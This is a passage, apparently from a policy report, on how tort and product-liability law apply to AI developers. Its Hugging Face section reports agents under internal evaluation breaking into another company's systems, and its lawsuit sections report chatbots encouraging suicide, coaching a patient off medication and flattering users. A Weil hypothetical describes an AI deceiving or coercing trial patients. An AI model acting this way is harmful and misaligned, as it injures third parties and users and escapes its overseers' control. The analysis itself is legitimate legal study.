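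The hospital's case falls between the two. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If the judge treats the harm to the hospital's computers and data as property damage, the hospital can claim the $2 million in repairs and probably the lost income that followed. If the judge treats the whole loss as financial, the hospital may get nothing. Software companies have long benefited from these limits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes an "implicit liability wall" around software, because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world. Still, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines sue for gross negligence over losses that Delta put at $500 million.

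The rule matters to the wider dispute because much of the damage in the attack that Amodei forecasts would presumably be lost business. A developer that expects to pay for deaths and broken machines, but not for a week of lost trade across the economy, will underinvest in preventing the attack even if it can pay every judgment against it.

### Free speech, Section 230 and the small print

Developers may also argue that a lawsuit over what a model wrote violates the First Amendment. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, bases this argument on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In that case, two people ate poisonous mushrooms in 1988 after relying on an encyclopedia, needed liver transplants and sued the publisher. A federal appeals court held that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. For similar reasons, another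 appeals court rejected a mother's suit against the maker of *Dungeons & Dragons* over her son's suicide.

FIRE fears that broad liability would lead developers to close off whole subjects, because they cannot read every answer before a user sees it. That risk is real for questions about medicine, chemicals or home repairs, where a cautious refusal can also leave someone worse off. But the *Winter* court distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. An agent that enters a computer system without permission is even less like a book. FIRE accepts that an agent's actions may not raise the same First Amendment issues as written information.

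Cases in which a model helped a criminal fall somewhere in the middle. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and a frontier developer is unlikely to concede that.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gives developers a weaker defence. It shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to Carl Schonander and Mark MacCarthy, people generally accept that it does not cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content (*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, 2026). A developer could still try to use it when a model merely repeats what a user or a website wrote.

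Contracts protect developers mainly against their own customers. One large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A third party such as the hospital never agreed to those terms, so they can't stop it from suing, but they may still determine who ultimately pays. If a small accounting firm runs an agent that damages a stranger's files, the stranger might sue both the firm and the developer, and the contract might leave the firm with the bill. The firm would then have the incentive to prevent such damage but less ability to do so, because only the developer could have retrained the model.

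### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it used only internally, and blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

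Product liability fits this case poorly because it applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product, and OpenAI had done neither with the research model. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on other law. The product-liability exposure that Sacks warned of comes mainly from released models.

A negligence claim does not require a sale. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, that OpenAI failed to take that care, and that this failure caused the break-in. A company that creates a risk to strangers ordinarily owes them care, and no outside criminal intervened between OpenAI's test and the damage. The parties would probably argue about how carefully OpenAI had isolated its agents, whether earlier tests had given any warning, and how soon its staff could have noticed and stopped the attack.

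OpenAI might answer that its precautions matched those of other developers. Courts give weight to industry standards in deciding what reasonable care requires, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. But courts do not have to accept those standards. In 1932 Judge Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

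A court might let a jury infer carelessness from the break-in. English judges allowed this inference in an 1863 case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. Jurors can draw it when the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm and such accidents rarely happen without carelessness. OpenAI controlled the test, but nobody has run enough such tests to know how often a careful company loses control of its agents.

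If OpenAI's employees had broken into Hugging Face in the course of their work, OpenAI would have been liable for it, even if it had supervised them well. AI agents are software, not employees, so Hugging Face must prove that a person made a careless decision. Even then, the economic-loss rule could defeat much of its claim if the agents did not damage anything a court regards as property.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims sue for the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring their systems, and for revenue they lose when service is interrupted. But it requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The Act also expressly excludes suits for negligently designed software. Trespass to chattels, a tort covering interference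 with someone's belongings that some courts have extended to computers, also requires a deliberate act. A claimant would have a stronger case if OpenAI's staff had seen the attack and let it continue.

Hugging Face might therefore prove that OpenAI was careless and still recover little. The law that does cover its losses requires intent, which OpenAI probably lacked. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who favours using tort law against catastrophic AI risks, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it and still leave nobody liable under existing law, as Stanciuc reports. His warning applies to agents whose developer took reasonable care. A careless developer whose agents injured a patient or destroyed equipment would face a much greater risk of liability.

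### Blasting, early aircraft and common use

Treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity would close part of the gap, because Hugging Face would not have to prove a sale or carelessness. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

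Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI qualifies as ultrahazardous because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with blasting and handling nuclear waste.

Courts have been strict about the first condition. In 1990, after a railway car leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner of a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability, because a careful company could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore enough. OpenAI could try the same argument, but it would have to say that proper care would have contained its agents, which would help Hugging Face prove negligence. If OpenAI said that no reasonable precaution would have worked, it would be describing an abnormally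 dangerous activity. Hugging Face could plead both negligence and strict liability, leaving OpenAI to choose which to resist harder. But the first condition concerns physical harm, so a break-in that caused only financial loss would still be a bad test case for strict liability.

Common use is the more serious objection. Courts have held that even driving, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, is too common for this kind of liability. A claimant may not overcome this objection by arguing that only a few companies train frontier models, even if many people use them. The Institute's commentary treats supplying gas and electricity as common, although few companies do it, because their pipes and wires reach most buildings. A frontier model that serves a large part of the population looks rather similar.

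A narrower definition of the activity is more convincing. Running hundreds of highly capable, unreleased agents that might get onto the internet is rare, and the public doesn't use such agents. A judge could impose strict liability for such tests without extending it to every business that runs a chatbot. The distinction would matter in a case like Hugging Face.

Bryan Choi, the law professor whom the Times editorial board cites, finds a precedent in early aviation. In 1922 the commissioners who draft model laws for the states proposed making aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and about twenty states adopted the rule. It protected people who had not chosen to fly, while passengers still had to prove negligence. As flying became safer and more common, most states went back to requiring people on the ground to prove negligence too. An AI rule modelled on this would protect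 companies like Hugging Face, leave paying customers to ordinary law, and lapse once developers had learned to control their agents.

The comparison also shows that legislatures would probably have to act, since state legislatures, rather than judges, made most of the change for aircraft. A court could extend the doctrine to frontier AI on its own, but it would have to stretch both conditions, and Sacks cannot count on that when he says existing law is enough.

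### The European directive

The European Union has made some of these questions easier for claimants. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Information such as the text of an e-book is still not a product under the directive, a distinction similar to the one in the mushroom case.

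The claimant must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. American claimants already have broad rights to documents, but many European claimants do not. The court must also presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose ordered evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

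Another presumption could matter most for AI. If the technical complexity of a case makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. The company can then try to prove otherwise. In the hospital case, the patient's family would not have to explain exactly how training produced the dangerous behaviour. The company would also remain fully liable to the family even if the criminal's conduct contributed to the harm, and it could not use a contract to avoid that liability.

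But the directive limits who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, so the hospital and the pharmacy could not. People can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property used only for business, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial loss. A company is also not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and in most member states it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive, because it is a company and OpenAI had not released the research model.

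Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for others to study would normally be exempt. A company that publishes an open-weight model to attract paying customers might not be, and a business that builds the model into its own commercial product can be liable for it. American law has no comparable exception. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving something away has never entitled anyone to cause harm without consequences, and that the rule for open-source AI should not depend on how open it is.

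In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. This could have helped businesses as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a hacked European company has to rely on its own country's fault law. Constantin says Europe reached the same conclusion about liability as Sacks, but Sacks wants liability to replace regulation, whereas the EU uses it alongside the AI Act, which regulates AI in advance.

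### The bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act at the end of September 2025. It would classify every AI system as a product and let people sue in federal court. The *AI LEAD Act* would provide four grounds for a claim: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care, and even if someone had misused the system in a foreseeable way.

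Several provisions would address difficulties in the hospital case. The definition of a design includes a system's "unexpected skills or behaviors" as well as the choice of training data, so a developer could not argue that it did not design the model's behavior. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, as Lior suggests. Harm would include financial injury, which would remove much of the economic-loss problem. Developers could not use their terms to waive claims or unreasonably limit liability. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business that deployed its system could be held liable in its place.

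The bill would do much less for Hugging Face. Strict liability would depend on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and the usual test for careless design has the same limit. A claimant would not have to prove an alternative design if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out, the bill does not define that phrase. The bill's list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general but not companies, although its main section's title refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A state attorney general might have to bring the case instead.

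Bexis (2025), a defence lawyer who writes for a blog on drug and medical-device litigation, objects that the bill's findings appear to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. The bill would also leave stronger state protections in place, so developers would still face rules that differ by state.

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft covers harm caused by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That standard is much closer to the tiger rule than to the product liability Sacks invokes. It would also address Weil's concern about agents that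 cause harm when nobody was careless.

A week earlier, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had announced a bill aimed more directly at incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the federal hacking law to developers who fail to install reasonable safeguards when they know, or have reason to know, that an agent can hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers could face criminal as well as civil liability. Claimants would have to prove something close to negligence instead of intent, which they can't prove, under a statute that already recognises the financial costs of a break-in.

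None of the three proposals is law. The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to a committee when it was introduced, and Trahan's text is still a discussion draft. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who will then control both chambers, are preparing their own proposals on AI liability.

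President Trump could veto a liability bill, but his officials would find it awkward to oppose one. In September his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Existing law does not go that far, but the CLAIM Act would come closer.

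## What lawsuits and settlements have changed so far

Sacks and Zuckerberg describe liability as a pressure that developers already feel, even without action by Congress. If they are right, the lawsuits so far should show it. The first prominent suit over a death linked to a chatbot dates only from October 2024, and no jury is known to have held a developer liable for a death or injury that its chatbot allegedly caused. Companies have nevertheless settled claims and changed their products, and one has gone bankrupt.

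### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to fictional companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google that October for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. She alleged that the company did not tell her or offer him help when he wrote about suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

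In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design. Courts had previously hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, and kept Google in the case as an alleged component supplier.

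Character and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The agreement came just under two years after her son's death, which is quick for a contested case. But the companies did not disclose the terms, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other developers learned that a claim like Garcia's can survive a motion to dismiss, but without knowing how much losing one would cost, they can't work out how much safety is worth paying for.

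Character first built a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That was a large concession for a company with a young audience, but Garcia's suit was only one of several pressures behind it. *Families sue AI firm after children's suicides* (News, 2025) describes others from September 2025, when three more families sued, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies including Character, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The lawsuits contributed to some of this pressure too, since the Los Angeles Times credits them with prompting California's politicians to act.

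### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character?

On 12 October 2026, Character filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company itself partly blamed legal problems, citing "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

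Character's court papers suggest that litigation was not the main cause. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly on computing and salaries, and estimated its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Selling every asset at that value would have covered its losses for only about six months to a year. Google had also licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Character would have needed a rescue even without the lawsuits, though they may have made investors and buyers more reluctant to provide one.

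People with claims against Character can still recover something, though probably much less than they would from a healthy company. The bankruptcy filing halts most private suits against Character and turns the claimants into creditors. They rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share what remains with the other unsecured creditors. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to Character's intellectual property, and a buyer for the rest of the business could add to that. Character expected to complete the sale by early December and said it would wind down the app if nobody made an acceptable bid. Families who have already received their settlement money are in a better position than those still waiting or suing.

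Insurance may cover part of the claims. Claimants could also seek money from Google, which can pay any likely judgment. Bankruptcy does not normally protect a co-defendant, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held in Purdue Pharma that a bankruptcy plan cannot release third parties from claims without the claimants' consent. But Google says it had no role in designing or managing Character's models, so claimants who haven't settled with it would have to prove otherwise. Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which sued Character earlier in 2026, can generally continue their cases to stop unlawful conduct, but they cannot collect money ahead of other creditors.

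### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for a little over six months. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that the chatbot urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note, as Duffy (2025) reported in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*.

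The Raines also alleged that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This helps them show that a safer design was available.

OpenAI responded on the day of the suit by publishing its plans for better safeguards and acknowledging that the existing ones can become less reliable in long conversations. In mid-September, on the day of the Senate hearing, Altman announced a system for estimating users' ages and said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls by the end of the month.

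No judge had ruled by then, so OpenAI was reacting to the filing of the suit and the attention it attracted. The effects of litigation and publicity are hard to separate here, as they were in Graham's study of cars, because the complaint made the teenager's conversations public. The Senate hearing and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry came within the same few weeks, and no source shows which of these pressures mattered most to the company.

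The Raines' case has moved slowly. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that it and similar suits be handled together, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. By December 2026, twenty months after Adam Raine's death, no verdict or settlement had been reported.

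Three more suits, filed in October 2026, concern a 15-year-old who died by suicide and two people who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

### The suit by Bowen Wan's parents

Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died in February 2026, sued OpenAI and Altman over medical advice from ChatGPT. Wan had epilepsy and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision. Her parents allege that it then gave her a plan to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed the change, according to International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*.

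The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Rai reports in *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* that the level of the drug in her body was about a fifth of the lowest effective level. The low level supports her parents' account but does not prove it, since people who take their medication properly sometimes die this way too.

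Their lawyers build on the Raines' argument about copyright. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule users cannot override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less weight. The parents want the same hard limit on advice about prescription drugs. OpenAI could answer that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that a blanket refusal would deprive many of them of useful help. The case has joined the coordinated proceedings in San Francisco, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

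Wan used GPT-4o, the model that Raine used and that features in many of the other suits. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after the estimated date of her death. OpenAI had announced the decision in January, so her parents' suit cannot have caused it. The earlier suits may have contributed, although OpenAI attributed the removal to low use, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

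OpenAI had tried to replace GPT-4o in August 2025, before the Raines sued. Some customers complained that its successor lacked the warm personality they were used to, and OpenAI let paying subscribers switch back. This counts against Zuckerberg's confidence in the market. Customers do push developers to build agents that follow instructions, but some also wanted the agreeable manner that, according to the Raines, contributed to their son's death.

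### When a user harms someone else

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Victims and their families have brought three suits in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or helped him. In one, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss all three. It argued that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

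The second argument resembles one that Character lost in another Florida federal court, but that ruling does not bind this judge. No decision had been reported by December. Developers may learn more from this case than from any other pending one about the danger Sacks described, in which a criminal uses a released model to attack other people. A ruling that OpenAI owes nothing for a user's crime would make the "massive" exposure he warned of look much smaller.

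Other suits raise the same question. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate says ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's suit is among the coordinated cases, and OpenAI has failed to stop his estate's suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In September 2026, the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

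Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued his AI company in New York in January 2026 (St. Clair v. xAI) after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of her. She argued that Grok was defectively designed and a public nuisance. xAI countersued in Texas, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring the case there.

Musk's platform X had announced limits on such images the day before she sued. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator had opened an investigation. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to X's decision, but governments that could cut off the service had acted first.

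### Meta's $18 billion settlement

The largest payment in this record comes from a social media case, Meta's settlement of 26 August 2026. It covers nearly every US state and resolves claims about addictive design and claims that Meta misled parents. Of the maximum $18 billion, about $12.7 billion is guaranteed over ten years. The remaining $5.3 billion depends largely on whether other major platforms adopt similar protections, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?*. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) puts the maximum at $17.1 billion. The deal needed court approval.

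Meta also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day across both platforms unless a parent allows more, to block most features between midnight and 6 a.m., and to hide "like" counts by default. An independent auditor is to check compliance (Holt, 2026, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*). But Meta can keep the personalised recommendations that the states say exposed children to harmful material, though teenagers may choose a chronological feed instead.

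Meta settled seven years after the first internal warnings, and the last payment is a decade away. Its own researchers had warned in 2019 that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and a former employee, Frances Haugen, made their work public in 2021. The states investigated for about two years and sued in 2023. In 2026, New Mexico won its own case against Meta at trial, and in March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The trial of the states' case began in August, and Meta settled about a week later.

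Supporters of liability can say that the courts made Meta change its product for teenagers in almost every state, which Congress had not done, and that this took no new federal regulator. Anyone who designs a chatbot for children today has reason to expect to pay for any harm it causes. Meta's managers evidently did not expect this for their own product in 2019.

Critics can point out that the guaranteed payments average about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and that its shares rose on the day the settlement was announced. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Many of the children involved had grown up by the time Meta agreed to the new limits.

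Both readings are fair, but the critics' reading matters more for the claim that liability makes companies careful before harm occurs. The threat of lawsuits did not stop Meta from building the features or keeping them after its researchers warned about them. It may work better on the next company, which can learn from Meta's experience.

The settlement also gives Sacks less support than its size suggests. Four of the states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties under laws that state officials enforce, whereas an injured person in an ordinary product-liability suit can recover only damages. A platform that limits teenagers' use on its own may also lose them to TikTok or YouTube, so the states and Meta tied the last $5.3 billion to whether Meta's rivals accept similar limits. Amodei's case for a coordinated slowdown starts from the same worry about acting alone.

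### The pending cases and the largest risks

There is no agreed total of pending suits against AI developers. OpenAI alone faces dozens of private suits alleging that ChatGPT helped users plan mass shootings or other violence, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. At least ten states have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October, and California has brought a separate case. Most of the private suits concern suicide, self-harm, delusions, violence by users or bad medical advice. A Florida pastor, for example, says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

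The eight states rely on consumer-protection law and public nuisance, a doctrine covering conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a whole community. They want penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and they also ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports OpenAI's reply that it has introduced protections for different age groups and will keep improving them. Realtid's *Åtta delstater stämmer OpenAI* reports that in August the company had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that they cannot use during certain hours. The launch came two months after Florida sued, but also in the same month as Meta's trial.

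California is suing OpenAI over an actual loss of control. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly testing experimental models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and cites the July attack on Hugging Face. He calls the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI says it investigated the models' behaviour openly and the suit singles it out for a problem facing every major developer. The case could establish what the law requires of a company testing dangerous agents. But the state is enforcing its own laws, so a victory would not show that a hacked company can recover its losses through product liability.

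On 12 November, a coalition including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI went further. It sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups base the case on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They cite recent attacks by AI agents and the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their successors. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also names biological weapons, but none of the known suits seeks compensation for a biological attack.

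The coalition uses the executives' own warnings as evidence, including Amodei's suggestion of a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If that works, other executives will have a reason to keep such estimates to themselves. The coalition will probably struggle, since judges are reluctant to halt an entire field of research over harm that has not yet happened. Florida's narrower request, for a ban on new OpenAI models without outside oversight, was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models.

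The lawsuits and settlements so far are weak evidence of how liability law would handle a large cyberattack or an engineered disease. The chatbot cases have identifiable victims and recorded conversations, which a large cyberattack might not leave behind. Companies have also mostly made changes they could readily accept, such as parental controls and limits for minors, and have not had to give up a valuable capability. And a developer can learn from the first death and prevent others like it, whereas the first disaster of the kind Amodei fears could be enormous.

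Some of these differences favour liability. In a suicide case, the company can argue that the user's own decision caused the death. OpenAI could not blame a user for the attack on Hugging Face, so causation would be easier to prove if its agents ever did much greater damage. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the absence of successful suits over one does not show that liability fails to prevent them. If a developer holds back a dangerous model for fear of a lawsuit, there is no case to count because nobody was harmed.

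## Harms larger than a company can pay for

Lawsuits deter a developer poorly if the harm exceeds everything it owns, even when the victims are certain to win. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a judgment-proof company treats damages greater than its assets as if they were equal to its assets.

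Suppose a developer could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $300 billion disaster. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.5% is worth $1.5 billion to society (0.5% of $300 billion) but only $0.5 billion to the company (0.5% of $100 billion), because the victims would bear the other $200 billion of any disaster. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, a company that looks only at its own money will skip it, even if every victim would sue and win.

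Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. If a court would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, installing it removes the company's entire expected liability of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion). The company would then pay up to $1 billion for the safeguard, twice as much as under strict liability but still less than it is worth. So if a developer can't pay for the worst outcome and courts know what care requires, the stricter rule Citron proposes could weaken the developer's reason to take a particular precaution.

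Large companies sometimes cause harms they cannot fully pay for. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. The trust that compensates individual victims has paid about 70% of the value of their claims.

A leading AI developer might have about $100 billion to pay with. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates from the company's stock-market filing that it has about $131 billion on hand. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), but victims couldn't collect that much, because the company's shares would be worth far less after its model caused a disaster. Google and Meta also have large advertising profits to lose, so Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for his own company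 than for its younger rivals.

Shareholders risk even less than the company does. Under limited liability they can lose only what they invested, so nobody could pursue them for the missing $200 billion. An essay in Common Dreams calls this a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or some other arrangement will deal with the harm a company does to others. The essay argues that this assumption fails for a catastrophe, which no fund can pay for afterwards. A large company can also put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts usually make the parent company pay only if it has abused the legal separation between the two companies.

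In Noema, Weil describes a more extreme case in which an AI system kills one million people. Even at $1 million a death, the damages would be $1 trillion. He argues that once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does. And if a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. This forecast could be right even if catastrophe is unlikely, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 billion.

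Sacks could answer that executives would also die in such a disaster, which should frighten them more than any lawsuit. That holds only if they believe the danger is real, and in that case their own judgement is protecting the public and liability adds nothing.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil wants courts to make companies pay earlier, in cases where they can afford the damages. A jury would award someone who suffered a smaller harm punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the same conduct had risked. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, who fall ill and sue. The developer had released a system whose goals it didn't understand, and was lucky that the system didn't do something much worse.

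Each claimant's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. CP is the claimant's own loss and CT is the total loss that courts can compensate, so CP/CT is the claimant's share. EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If measures that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable injuries.

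Suppose that releasing the system carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would leave $10 trillion of harm unpaid. The expected unpaid harm, N, is then $10 billion. Suppose also that the patients lost $100 million in total, and that one patient with a typical injury lost $1 million. She would receive 1% of N, or $100 million, in punitive damages on top of her $1 million. If the developer had prevented half of the patients' injuries without making the disaster less likely, it would still owe $10 billion in punitive damages, divided among fewer people. It could reduce that sum only by reducing N, or avoid it entirely by preventing every compensable injury.

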